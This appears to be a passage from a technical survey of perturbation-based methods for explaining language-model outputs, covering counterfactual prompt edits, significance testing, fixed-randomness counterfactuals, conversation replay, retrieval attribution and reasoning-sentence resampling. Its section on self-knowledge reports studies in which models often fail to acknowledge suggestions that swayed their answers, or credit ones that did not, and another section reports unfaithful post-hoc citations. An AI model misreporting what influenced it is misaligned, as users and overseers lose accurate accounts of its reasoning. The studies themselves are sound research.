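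In the sentiment study, the explanations usually contained more than one sentence. Llama's continuations of one prompt, a philosophical argument about whether owning a dog is an inherent right, had an average negative sentiment of 0.96. Masking two sentences together, one calling any infringement on dog ownership immoral and the other condemning coercion against a person's dog, brought the average to 0.00. Masking the infringement sentence together with a question about which things are rights brought it to −0.14. Masking the infringement and coercion sentences also worked for OLMo. Scores for separate sentences would not have shown that the infringement sentence had to be masked in both cases but that masking it alone wasn't enough.

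### Which came first?

In their 2026 paper, Goethals and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, they are the first to apply counterfactual explanations to full text outputs. CELL searched for changed prompts that alter a complete response a year and a half earlier. The 2026 paper doesn't cite it, perhaps because CELL's explanations are called contrastive rather than counterfactual. Luss and colleagues made a similar claim in the first version of the CELL paper, that theirs were the first contrastive explanation methods to need only query access, but they dropped that wording when they revised the paper in February 2025.

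Goethals and colleagues also claim, more narrowly, to be the first to systematically adapt the standard notion of counterfactual explanations to generators with a classifier attached. This claim is easier to defend because CELL's search returns one changed prompt and evaluates it using one response. Prompt-counterfactual explanations keep Martens and Provost's definition of an explanation as a set of words to remove, and add a rule for responses that vary.

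CELL suits someone who has one puzzling answer and wants to see what would have changed it, without naming a property in advance. Prompt-counterfactual explanations are better for a company that already knows which property worries it, such as partisanship or toxicity, and needs to know how often it occurs. They require a reliable classifier for that property, which exists for toxicity but may not exist for something like subtly bad legal advice.

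### Tokens that are jointly responsible

Both searches look for a small change that produces a chosen effect. A search can also fix the size of the change and look for the largest effect. *XPROMPT* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that does this, and the published version, *JoPA* (2025), renamed it Joint Prompt Attribution.

Chang and colleagues give the example prompt "Write a story about a doctor and his patient". Removing either "doctor" or "patient" changes little, because a story about one will probably include the other. Leave-one-out therefore gives both words low scores, and they say it would rank "his" first. Removing both words removes any hint of a medical setting.

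JoPA looks for the $k$ tokens that lower the probability of the original response $y$ most when they disappear together:

$$\max_{m}\; p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid m\odot x)\quad\text{with exactly } k \text{ tokens masked.}$$

The mask $m$ has a zero for each masked token and a one for every other token. The search computes a gradient once to estimate how much each token matters and masks the top $k$. It then repeatedly swaps a masked token for an unmasked one, picking tokens with large gradients more often, and keeps the swap if the original response becomes less likely.

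JoPA isn't a black-box method because it uses the gradient, but the rest of the method needs only the probability of the original response. With random swaps, it would work through an interface that reports log probabilities. The search would be less efficient, since variants that left the gradient out of either the starting point or the swaps ended with worse sets.

Chang and colleagues tested JoPA with $k=3$ on about 110 prompts from each of three datasets. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the table shows the share of the original response's probability that remained after masking three prompt tokens (lower is better).

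| Prompts | Random tokens | Leave-one-out (Captum) | Integrated gradients | JoPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.842 | 0.602 | 0.726 | 0.549 |
| News | 0.944 | 0.910 | 0.817 | 0.604 |
| Mental health questions | 0.958 | 0.760 | 0.836 | 0.710 |

JoPA had an advantage on this test because it searches for exactly what the test measures. However, it also did best when Chang and colleagues had the model write a new response and measured its similarity to the original. Its lead over leave-one-out is largest for news, perhaps because news texts repeat their main points and so contain more words that can stand in for each other. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, though. On a second model, Vicuna-7B, JoPA also beat leave-one-out on all three datasets, but its lead on news was only 0.059, compared with 0.306 on LLaMA-2.

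JoPA took about 15 seconds per prompt, while Captum took 1,170 to 1,807 seconds. Much of this gap must come from the implementation, because leave-one-out needs only one rescoring pass per prompt token.

Chang and colleagues call the result a counterfactual explanation, but the term applies only loosely because JoPA doesn't require the output to change in any specified way. After JoPA masked three tokens in the news prompts, LLaMA-2's new responses still had an average cosine similarity of 0.841 to the originals. In many cases, the model probably wrote much the same thing even without the three most influential tokens the search could find.

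| | CELL | Prompt-counterfactual explanations | JoPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set in advance | How the new response must compare with the old | How often, or how strongly, a property may appear | How many tokens to mask |
| What the search looks for | The smallest edit | Sets of units with nothing superfluous | The largest drop in probability |
| In place of the original words | New words | Underscores | A mask |
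| Access | Text | Text | Probabilities and gradients |

### What "minimal" means

All three methods are meant to find a small change, but they define "small" differently. Goethals and colleagues use the older definition, which requires an explanation to be irreducible, meaning that no part of it would be enough on its own. An irreducible set needn't be the smallest one. For the headline "TikTok Sues to Block U.S. Ban: Read the Lawsuit", the share of Llama's articles that leaned right fell from nine in ten to the threshold or below when the search masked any one of "Sues", "Ban" or "the". Masking "TikTok" and "Read" together also worked, although neither did alone, so that pair is irreducible even though it is twice the size of the other explanations.

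CELL has the stricter aim of minimising the size of the edit, but its search isn't guaranteed to find the smallest one. Each round builds on earlier changes, and a change from the first round may be unnecessary by the third. A user could check for this by undoing one change at a time and seeing whether the response still contradicts the original. For an eight-word edit, this takes at least eight more queries, which seems worthwhile to find out which words mattered.

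The number of edited words is also a poor measure of how much a prompt's meaning has changed. Changing "a dinner without nuts" to "a dinner with nuts" edits one word and reverses the request, while changing it to "an evening meal that contains no nuts" edits most of the words and keeps the request the same. A search that minimises the number of edited words will rank the reversal above the paraphrase. This suits a developer testing whether a chatbot respects restrictions, who wants to see the response change when the restriction is reversed. A developer testing whether the chatbot responds consistently would learn more from a paraphrase that changed the response.

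The threshold also affects which sets of words count as explanations. PCE-1's published results include words that, when masked, reduce the share of right-leaning articles to exactly 5/10, so half the articles still lean right. With a threshold of 2/10, both of Llama's explanations for the RFK headline would no longer qualify, since masking either one leaves three right-leaning articles in ten. The search would then move on to larger sets. With few runs per prompt, chance can also affect whether a set meets the threshold, and a set that looks irreducible may contain a word it doesn't need.

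### Several explanations at once

In the toxicity study, Llama's prompts had 5.00 explanations on average. Five was the maximum, so the search reached its limit on every prompt, and there could have been many more. A prompt can have several correct explanations because each one only identifies words without which the property would have fallen below the threshold. If a toxic continuation depends on four words together, removing any one of them prevents it, so each of the four words provides a correct explanation.

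Sets of words can therefore distinguish between two cases that have the same Shapley values. In the earlier example, where two sentences state the same date, the only explanation is the pair. If the answer needs both sentences, each one is an explanation by itself.

An incomplete list of explanations can mislead. For the fragment "band of merry Trump-", the search reports "a", "band", "of", "merry" and "it's". Because "Trump-" is missing, a reader might conclude that the name had nothing to do with the toxic text. But the search stops after the five words that lower the score most, and masking "Trump-" might also have lowered the count enough, for example from 27 to 2.

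An empty list is also ambiguous. For "NPR editor who alleged left-wing bias at network suspended", all ten of Llama's articles leaned right and the search found no explanation. Goethals and colleagues point out that such a result can be informative, because if a model leans one way whatever the prompt says, removing words won't change that. The cause is then in the model, not the prompt. But the search also stops after 60 seconds, so it may have missed a pair or triple of words whose removal would have changed the lean. A tool should report whether the search finished or ran out of time.

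There are often many valid explanations, so someone has to choose which to show. The score is one criterion, but a more practical one is whether the user can change the words involved. A journalist who wants a neutral article about a lawsuit can't leave the parties out of the headline, but could drop "salacious" or "stunning".

### Knowing what to remove and knowing what to write

Removing "horrible" from the prompt would make the stories more positive. This explains why the stories are negative, but it is bad advice for someone who wants a horror story, because the same word may produce both what the user wants and the unwanted property. Goethals and colleagues note that it is unclear whether GPT-2 could write a horrible story about a dog without the sentiment being consistently negative.

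The search tests only the effect of removing words, and replacing them creates a new prompt with its own effects. Goethals and colleagues replaced the 20 headline words that stood out in the explanations with synonyms from ChatGPT, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu". The share of right-leaning articles fell from 49.8% to 31.4%, below the 38.3% for random headlines. This is good evidence that rewording a headline can remove much of the slant while keeping the subject. It doesn't show that the explanations picked the right words, because the study didn't test replacing other words with synonyms.

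The sentiment study did include such a comparison. The original story prompts had an average negative sentiment of 0.39. Paraphrasing the sentences identified by the explanations reduced it to 0.28, and paraphrasing the same number of random sentences reduced it to 0.31. Most of the improvement therefore came from paraphrasing itself, regardless of which sentences were chosen. GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases, and Goethals and colleagues note that chatbots tend to rephrase things in a more positive tone. The comparison also somewhat understates the value of the explanations, since 31.6% of the random choices included a sentence from the explanation.

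CELL returns a complete prompt with some words replaced, but it chooses the replacements because they lead to a worse or contradictory response, which shows the user what to avoid. To get advice on what to write, one could reverse the preference score and search for a small edit that leads to a better response to the original request. The shared judge would then be a more serious problem, because the user would act on the result. If a search tries 50 prompts and keeps the one whose response a preference model scores highest, that prompt may be better, or the model may only be overrating its response.

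For the dog story, the user would have to decide what "horrible" was supposed to convey. It could mean "scary", "sad" or "badly written", and GPT-2 may respond differently to a prompt using each of these. The search didn't include any of them, so the user would need to generate a separate batch of stories for each.

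## Telling the effect of a change from random variation

Suppose a chatbot recommends the train in 60% of its replies to a travel question and the plane in 40%. A user deletes the word "please", asks again and gets the plane instead of the train. The deletion may have had no effect, because the original prompt also produces the plane 40% of the time. Every method that regenerates the response has this problem, but rescoring avoids it because the probability of a given response to a given prompt is fixed.

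### One response or many

With sampling, a prompt determines only a distribution, which gives every possible response a probability. "Why did the chatbot recommend the train?" can therefore mean two things:

- "Why this response?" is about one draw from the distribution, and luck is part of the answer. Nothing in the prompt explains why this particular reply was among the 60% and not the 40%.
- "Why responses like this?" is about the 60% itself. Parts of the prompt can explain that figure, because removing them can change it.

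The prompt-counterfactual search addresses the second question by counting responses with some trait, but often in batches of only ten.

### False explanations from small samples

Suppose a trait, such as a right-leaning slant, appears in 60% of the responses to a prompt. A search masks each word in turn, generates ten responses and counts fewer than five with the trait as a change. If masking a word has no effect, it still passes this test with probability

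$$\sum_{h=0}^{4}\binom{10}{h}\,0.6^{h}\,0.4^{10-h}\approx 0.17 .$$

With 20 such words, the search finds 3.3 false explanations on average, and the chance of at least one is 97%. If the trait appears in 80% of responses, the probability per word falls to about 0.006, and the average for 20 words falls to 0.13 false explanations.

In their main study, Goethals and colleagues also accepted words that left exactly five right-leaning articles out of ten, which raises the probabilities to 0.37 and 0.03. Their search then tests pairs of words. Even under the stricter rule, about 17 of the 20 words would remain, forming 136 pairs that could each pass by chance. If no word in the prompt matters, the search would therefore usually return five explanations, its maximum, unless it ran out of time.

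The base rate is also an estimate. A prompt whose true rate is 60% produces the trait in at least eight of ten responses 17% of the time, so it can look like a prompt with a rate of 80%. In the headline about RFK Jr., Llama's count fell from eight to three when the search masked "RFK". Masking a word with no effect would leave a count of three or fewer only 0.09% of the time if the true rate was 80%, but 5% of the time if it was 60%, which is not negligible when the headline has ten words that could be masked. OLMo's drop to zero after the search masked "Trump" is much harder to attribute to luck, because even at a base rate of 60% it would happen by chance only 0.01% of the time.

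Taking more samples doesn't help much if the base rate is close to the threshold. In the toxicity study, OLMo wrote toxic text in six of 100 runs for a prompt about Breitbart and the Confederate flag, and the threshold was five. The search is only used to explain prompts that exceed the threshold in their first batch, and this selects for batches that were high by chance. If the true rate were 3%, a batch would contain six or more toxic texts 8% of the time. At that rate, masking a word with no effect would leave at most one toxic text 19% of the time. The prompt has 17 words, so about three would meet that mark by chance. The search reported five words that left zero or one toxic texts when masked, and chance could account for much of that list.

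### The cost of more samples and stricter rules

Testing many words raises the chance of a false explanation. A standard correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false explanation among 20 words below 5%, the test for each word must have a false positive rate of at most 0.25%. This table applies the correction to the example with a base rate of 60%. The fourth column gives the chance of detecting a word whose removal halves the rate to 30%.

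| Responses per prompt | What counts as a change | False explanations among 20 words | Real effect detected | Responses in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Fewer than 5 | 3.3 | 85% | 210 |
| 10 | At most 1 (corrected) | 0.03 | 15% | 210 |
| 40 | At most 14 (corrected) | 0.02 | 81% | 840 |
| 100 | Fewer than 50 | 0.3 | Over 99% | 2,100 |
| 100 | At most 45 (corrected) | 0.03 | Over 99% | 2,100 |

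With ten responses, the correction removes nearly all the false explanations but also most of the real ones. Forty responses restore most of the lost sensitivity but take four times as much computation. The table treats the 60% as known, but in practice it has to be estimated from responses to the unmasked prompt. Extra responses to that prompt are worthwhile because every comparison uses them.

Testing in two stages takes fewer responses. The search first generates ten responses per word, then 100 new ones for each word that passed. In the example, about four words would pass, so the total would be around 610 responses instead of 2,100. The second batch has to be new because the search selected these words for having low counts in the first. The second stage can't recover a real effect that the first stage missed.

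### Testing for any shift in meaning

Counting requires a trait to count and a classifier that recognises it. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024), in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, proposed a test that needs neither. It uses only generated text and an embedding model:

1. Generate $k$ responses to the original prompt and $k$ to the changed one.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of original responses. This set of similarities, $P_0$, shows how much the responses vary when nothing has changed.
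3. Compute the similarity of every original response to every new one. This gives a second set, $P_1$.
4. Measure how much the two sets differ. The result, $\omega$, is the effect size.

For the last step, they use the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\omega=\tfrac12 D(P_0\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D(P_1\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P_0+P_1),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the two sets have the same distribution, $\omega$ is 0.

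Two finite samples almost always differ a little, so $\omega$ is rarely exactly 0 even when the change has no effect. The test therefore needs a null distribution, which is the distribution of $\omega$ expected from chance alone. If the change has no effect, the labels "original" and "new" are arbitrary. The test therefore pools all $2k$ responses, then repeatedly divides them at random into two groups and recomputes $\omega$. The p-value is roughly the share of random divisions with an $\omega$ at least as large as the observed one.

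Suppose three responses to the original prompt all suggest lentil soup and three to the changed prompt all suggest a nut roast. There are 20 ways to divide six responses into two labelled groups of three, and two of them separate the dishes completely. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold even though the dish changed completely. With four responses per prompt, it is 2/70, or 0.03. Testing 20 words at the 0.05 level with a Bonferroni correction would take at least six responses per prompt, even for a change this complete.

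The 2024 version shuffled the similarities instead of the responses. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) corrected this. Similarities that share a response are correlated, so shuffling them as if they were independent observations can make the evidence look stronger than it is. For example, twenty responses form 190 pairs, and one odd response affects 19 of them.

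The corrected test can still miss a large change. Suppose the original prompt leads to soup half the time and a nut roast half the time, and the changed prompt always leads to soup. Two original responses match about half the time, and so do an original response and a new one. $P_0$ and $P_1$ are therefore nearly identical. The test doesn't compare the new responses with each other, which would show that they no longer vary.

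### Doctors, comedians and paraphrases

In their main experiment, Rauba and colleagues put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" before a healthcare question. They expected medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and roles such as comedian or child to alter them. In the corrected version, none of the four medical roles had a significant effect on GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, while five of the eight tests with other roles showed one. Of the seven smaller models, only Llama-3.1-8B followed this pattern. Gemma-2-9B's answers changed significantly for doctor, nurse and medical practitioner, but not for any non-medical role.

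Rauba and colleagues conclude that the smaller models are less robust. Across nine models and eight roles, 18 of the 72 tests were significant at the 5% level, whereas chance alone would produce about four. Some of the effects must be real, but it is hard to tell which ones.

The conclusion that medical roles do not affect GPT-3.5's responses depends on which embedding model is used. The table shows $\omega$ for four roles, and an asterisk marks p < 0.05. The figures for Ada, OpenAI's embedding model, match those for GPT-3.5 in the main experiment.

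| Role | Ada | Jasper | Stella | Kalm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.21 | 0.07* | 0.07* | 0.03* |
| Medical supervisor | 0.17 | 0.09* | 0.08* | 0.05* |
| Comedian | 0.24 | 0.36* | 0.31* | 0.23* |
| Child | 0.33* | 0.48* | 0.41* | 0.35* |

With the other three embedding models, every role has a significant effect, including the medical ones. Rauba and colleagues emphasise that the child and comedian roles consistently have large effects, which is true of these three models. But an $\omega$ of 0.03 is significant in one column, while an $\omega$ of 0.24 is not significant in another, so the effect size means little without its null distribution.

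Nearly every edit to a prompt shifts some token's probability slightly, so a sufficiently sensitive test with enough responses will find a difference. A significant result shows that the responses changed, but not that the change matters. A result that isn't significant may only mean that there were too few responses. When Rauba and colleagues lengthened the prompt to 800 tokens or more, no role had a significant effect.

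The 2024 paper also tested paraphrases, which ideally shouldn't change the answer. Of them, 5% had a significant effect for GPT-3.5, 15% for GPT-4 and 45% for MagicPrompt, a small model. A test at the 5% level flags about 5% of changes that do nothing, so the GPT-3.5 figure is what one would expect if paraphrasing had no effect. But these results come from the earlier version of the test, so its p-values should be treated with caution.

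The test is more useful if researchers first decide which changes should matter. Rauba and colleagues asked models for advice on heart disease and varied the patient's details. Changing the name shouldn't affect the advice, but moving the cholesterol level into a different risk category should. They measured how often each model's answers changed in the two cases. Phi-3 detected the largest share of relevant changes when the false alarm rate on irrelevant ones was set at 1%, and Mistral-7B did when it was set at 5%.

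### Scoring every word

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, extended the approach to produce a score for each word. The method, distribution-based sensitivity analysis, replaces a word with close synonyms instead of removing it. GPT-4 supplies the synonyms, for example "respondent" for "defendant". For each synonym, the method generates a batch of responses and computes the energy distance,

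$$E=2\,\overline{d}(Y,Y')-\overline{d}(Y,Y)-\overline{d}(Y',Y').$$

Here $Y$ are the original responses, $Y'$ the new ones, and $\overline{d}$ the average cosine distance between responses from the two sets. The last term compares the new responses with each other, so $E$ detects the change that was missed in the dinner example. If soup and a nut roast are at distance 1, then $E=2(0.5)-0.5-0=0.5$. As before, shuffling the responses gives a p-value. The method averages the distances and p-values over the synonyms and over repeated occurrences of the word.

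This is expensive. With 40 responses per prompt and three synonyms per word, a prompt of 60 different words needs more than 7,200 responses.

In one example, the prompt was a software contract governed by California law. The highest-scoring words included "agreement" and "California", while "product" and "governed" had little influence. In another example, a clinical case, none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect, which Rauba and colleagues take as confirmation that the model is stable.

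Averaging the p-values makes that conclusion doubtful. If one synonym changes the diagnosis (p = 0.001) and two others do nothing (p = 0.5 each), the average is 0.33, and the word appears harmless. Yet the example was motivated by an incident in which a single word significantly altered a system's output. Reporting the result for each synonym, with a correction for the number of tests, would show which substitution was dangerous.

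Rauba and colleagues also compared the word rankings of seven models. The rank correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.44, with 0.14 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They interpret this as evidence that models are sensitive to different words, but noisy scores would also produce low correlations. They found that the correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became more stable with more responses. A more direct check would be to score the same prompt twice on the same model. If those two rankings also disagreed, the low correlations between models would be weak evidence that the models differ.

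### Keeping the randomness fixed

These tests all generate new responses with new randomness, so none of them explains a single response. A different approach is to determine what the model would have written if the prompt had changed but the random draws had stayed the same. In causal inference, this is a counterfactual in the strict sense, while changing the prompt and sampling again is an intervention. By that definition, the counterfactual explanations in the previous section are based on interventions.

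Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, keep the randomness fixed with a technique called the Gumbel-max trick. It samples each token in three steps:

1. Draw a random number for every token in the vocabulary from the Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right.
2. Add each token's number to its log probability.
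3. Pick the token with the highest total.

This picks each token with exactly its own probability. All the randomness is in the numbers from the first step, so one can save them and reuse them with a different prompt. In this example, the reply is one word, and the saved numbers are 0.3 for "train" and 0.4 for "plane".

| Prompt | Probability of "train" | Total for "train" | Total for "plane" | Reply |
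|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.60 | −0.21 | −0.52 | Train |
| Without "please" | 0.55 | −0.30 | −0.40 | Train |
| Without "I hate flying" | 0.30 | −0.90 | 0.04 | Plane |

For this draw, removing "I hate flying" changes the reply, but removing "please" does not. In 100 draws with shared random numbers, removing "please" would change about five replies, all from train to plane. If each reply used new numbers, about 49 of the 100 pairs would differ, mostly by chance.

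The trick also guarantees what Chatzi and colleagues call counterfactual stability: the choice can switch to another token only if that token's probability has risen relative to the original's. They illustrate the effect on longer responses with a chatbot's answer that its favourite colour is blue, "the color of the sea". If "blue" is changed to "purple" and the randomness is kept, the response continues with "the color of lavender", whereas with fresh randomness it might continue with a question to the user.

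Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, use the same trick to study changes inside the model. Given an existing text, their algorithm draws random numbers that would have made the model produce it, then reuses them with the altered model, so the original numbers don't need to have been saved. Many sets of numbers fit the same text, so the algorithm can produce several counterfactuals for it.

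Neither method works with text-only access. The calculation requires the log probability of every token that could be picked, and the user must control the random numbers or infer them from the probabilities. Reusing a random seed isn't always enough. Chatzi and colleagues point out that if a response is resumed partway through, the sampler restarts its random sequence, so the numbers no longer line up with the tokens. They instead save the state of the random number generator at every position. They ran their experiments on two open models.

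The answer also depends on how the system samples. Different samplers can produce the same probabilities but different counterfactuals, so two chatbots that behave identically over many runs could have different counterfactual responses. The Gumbel-max trick is one reasonable choice, but according to *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), its counterfactuals always increase the observed token's probability. In the example, once the chatbot has replied "train", the chance that it would also have done so without "please" is 92%, not 55%. That is desirable here, but not if the token's meaning changes with the prompt. If a chatbot picks "A" from a list and the edit swaps options A and B, making "A" more likely favours the option it did not pick.

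### Does temperature zero solve the problem?

A simpler approach is to set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely token. Each version of the prompt should then need only one response, and any difference between responses should come from the edit.

In practice, the same prompt can still lead to different responses. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order can depend on how a provider's servers group requests from different users. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response may then change too. A provider can also update the model between two queries. Goethals and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Atil and others whose title refers to the non-determinism of "deterministic" settings. Repeating the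 unchanged prompt a few times is a simple way to check for such variation.

Even when responses at temperature zero are perfectly repeatable, they can exaggerate or hide the effect of a change. If deleting "please" lowers the probability of "train" from 0.51 to 0.49, the reply at temperature zero switches from train to plane, and "please" looks decisive. Users of a chatbot that samples at a temperature of 1 would see the train recommended 49% of the time instead of 51%. As the timetable example showed, temperature zero can hide a large shift in probability if the most likely token stays the same.

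Temperature matters most for rare behaviour. Llama wrote toxic text in 27 of 100 runs for the "band of merry Trump-" fragment. At temperature zero, it would write the same continuation every time, and if that continuation weren't toxic, there would be no toxic text to explain. Chatzi and colleagues also note evidence that forcing a model to choose its tokens deterministically worsens its performance, so a developer may have good reason not to deploy it that way. An explanation at temperature zero would then describe a different system from the deployed one. It can still suggest which words to test, but the test should use the deployed temperature and enough responses to measure the effect.

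## Conversations, retrieved documents, reasoning and tools

Most of the prompts so far were single messages. A deployed chatbot usually also receives a system prompt, earlier turns of the conversation, documents from a search engine and results from tools such as calculators. Many models also write long reasoning before they answer. All of this is text, so one can divide it into units and remove them as before. But the model wrote some of the text itself in response to the rest, so changing one part would also have changed others.

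### Editing earlier turns

Luss and colleagues applied CELL, their search for a small edit that changes the response, to conversations. The search edited only the chatbot's earlier turns, looking for a change in a judged quality of its last reply, such as helpfulness. To measure that quality, they gave a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, the conversation and a written rubric, had it label the reply several times, and averaged the labels.

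In one conversation, the chatbot gave clear directions, but they became insufficient after CELL made the chatbot's previous turn less serious and less relevant. In another, the chatbot recognised an emergency, but an edit to the previous turn made its reply less urgent. Luss and colleagues conclude that a statement about a roommate harming themself had caused the urgency. In a third, making the chatbot's first turn sound more excited led to a more informative reply later. In the last, changing one word made the reply less helpful because the chatbot answered a different question, as it would if "Lyon" were changed to "Nice".

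The evidence is these four illustrated conversations. Without a success rate for dialogue, it is unclear how often the search finds such an edit, or how often a random edit of the same size would work as well.

### Fixed history and replay

Suppose a chatbot recommends the train to Lyon. The user asks when it leaves, and the chatbot replies, "At 8, from platform 3". The user then asks what to bring, and the chatbot suggests a book for the train. We can test whether the first recommendation influenced this suggestion by changing the recommendation from the train to the plane. There are three ways to treat the turns in between.

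| Procedure | Reply about the departure | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed history | Still "At 8, from platform 3" | The conversation contradicts itself |
| Replay with the recorded user messages | New, perhaps "At 9, from Terminal 1" | The user's messages may no longer fit |
| Replay with new user messages | New | Someone has to play the user |

With a fixed history, the chatbot may still suggest a book for the train, because "platform 3" implies a train. The first recommendation seems unimportant, even though it led to the reply about the platform. A fixed history measures only a turn's direct influence, just as scoring a span did when the earlier part of the response was kept. CELL has the same limit because it edits the conversation and generates only the last reply.

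Replay includes the indirect influence but takes more computation. In a conversation with ten replies, testing each of the first nine requires generating nine new replies with a fixed history and 45 with replay. Replay also fails when the user's next message doesn't fit the new reply, as when "Which platform?" follows a recommendation to fly.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used both procedures in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* to study tasks that a user reveals piece by piece over several turns. Models do worse on these tasks than when they receive the same tasks in a single message. In the first experiment, every earlier reply was replaced with "Acknowledged" and the model regenerated only the last one. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required function calls but fell by 0.133 on programming tasks.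 In a subset of 264 conversations, repeating "Acknowledged" to match the length of the original reply improved scores almost as much as using it once (0.068 against 0.069), so shorter conversations don't explain the effect.

The second experiment, Turn Surgery, replaced one of the model's replies at a time. The model then rewrote all its later replies while the user's messages stayed as recorded. Li and colleagues selected 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when given the whole task at once. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the outcome. On average, 57.6% of the replacements in a conversation did not change the outcome and 10.8% made it worse. A reply's distance from the last user message was almost unrelated to its effect (a correlation of −0.005), so a tool that examined only the latest turns would miss influential ones.

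Some of these improvements are probably due to chance. Li and colleagues set the temperature to zero, but when they reran the strongest replacement from each of 60 conversations twice, only 43 had an effect in the same direction all three times. They had also selected conversations that went badly, some of which might have gone better on a second attempt without any edit. Each conversation had about six replacements. If 5% of unedited replays succeed, six attempts have a 26% chance of at least one success. Replaying the conversations unedited would show how much of the 63.7% to discount.

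### When the model already knows the answer

Many chatbots search a collection of documents and add the results to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose a user asks when the Berlin Wall fell, a retrieved document contains the year 1989, and the chatbot answers "1989". The chatbot gives the same answer without the document because it learned the date in training, so leave-one-out gives the document a score of zero.

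Shapley values help with repeated documents but not here, because the second source is the model's own memory, which no change to the prompt can remove. The model answers "1989" for every subset of the documents, including the empty one, so every document scores zero.

A score of zero doesn't show whether the model used the document:

| Document | Model that relies on the document | Model that ignores it |
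|---|---|---|
| Says 1989 | 1989 | 1989 |
| Removed | 1989 | 1989 |
| Altered to say 1988 | 1988 | 1989 |

Altering the document distinguishes the two models, but it tests whether the document can determine the answer, not whether the chatbot needed it this time. A model that usually relies on documents might also reject a date that conflicts with its training data.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes corroborative sources, which support the answer, from contributive sources, which helped to cause it. The document about the Wall corroborates the answer, but removing it shows no contribution. A document that the model misreads contributes to the answer without corroborating it. Someone checking the date needs a corroborative source, while a developer who wants to know whether deleting an outdated document will correct a wrong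 answer needs the contributive one.

A chatbot may add citations after producing an answer, so they don't necessarily show which sources it used. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization, and in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* they found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control that they considered necessary and found a lower rate, about one in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. The control may explain part of the difference, but 57% was also the upper end of the earlier results. Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the model they were trained from, and one was slightly worse.

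Asking the model to cite its sources by number isn't reliable either. *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs* (2026) points out that requiring one source per sentence discourages answers that combine several documents, that models tend to overlook documents in the middle of a long prompt, and that they may not follow the instruction. Measuring each document's effect by removing documents is often practical because there are few of them. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) describes Shapley values for each retrieved document and each output token, in a setting with six documents. These have only 64 subsets, so sampling is unnecessary.

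### Do models know what influenced them?

A removal test can also check a chatbot's own account of what it relied on. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, gave models questions with information that pointed to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion. If the model gave that answer, they asked the question four more times without the information. They counted the information as influential if the answer came up at most once and as non-influential if it came up at least three times, and they left out cases where it came up twice.

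The test uses only four attempts, so its labels are noisy. If the model gives the suggested answer half the time without the suggestion, the test will by chance label the suggestion influential 31% of the time and non-influential 31% of the time. The labels are more reliable when the model's answers are consistently right or consistently wrong.

Zhou and colleagues tested eleven frontier models with user suggestions. When a suggestion had influenced the answer, nine models acknowledged it in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71% and GPT-5.5 acknowledged 55%, but they also credited 65% and 23%, respectively, of the suggestions that had made no difference. A user who wants to know whether the chatbot merely repeated their suggestion therefore learns more by asking again without it.

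Training can improve these statements. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned open models on the results of their own removal tests. For Qwen3-8B, balanced accuracy on user suggestions rose from 0.49 to 0.86. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on influential and non-influential information, and chance is 0.50. For notes in the system prompt, which the training had not covered, it rose only from 0.62 to 0.63. The small gain matters because users usually can't see the system prompt, let alone remove parts of it.

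### Resampling a sentence of the reasoning

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and this text makes it hard to measure influence by deleting parts of the input. Suppose a model's reasoning includes "The timetable says 8". If we delete the timetable from the prompt but keep the reasoning, the model will still answer "8", and the timetable will score close to zero. Deleting a sentence from the reasoning has the same problem, because later sentences may already contain its consequences.

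Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoid this by discarding everything after the point they want to test. To measure the importance of sentence $S_i$, they proceed as follows:

1. They keep the reasoning up to the sentence before $S_i$ and have the model continue from there 100 times. Each continuation begins with a new sentence $T_i$ and runs to a final answer.
2. They do the same with $S_i$ kept in place.
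3. From the first set, they drop every continuation in which $T_i$ means much the same as $S_i$, judged by embedding similarity.
4. They compare how often each final answer occurs in the two sets.

The importance of the sentence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\bigr].$$

Here $A$ is the final answer when $S_i$ stays, $A'$ is the final answer when the model writes $T_i$ instead, and $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from". Suppose 90% of continuations reach the answer 19 and 10% reach 20 when the sentence stays, but 40% reach 19 and 60% reach 20 when the model replaces it. The importance is then 0.4 log(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.1) = 0.75. The measure is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the sentence made the correct answer more or less likely.

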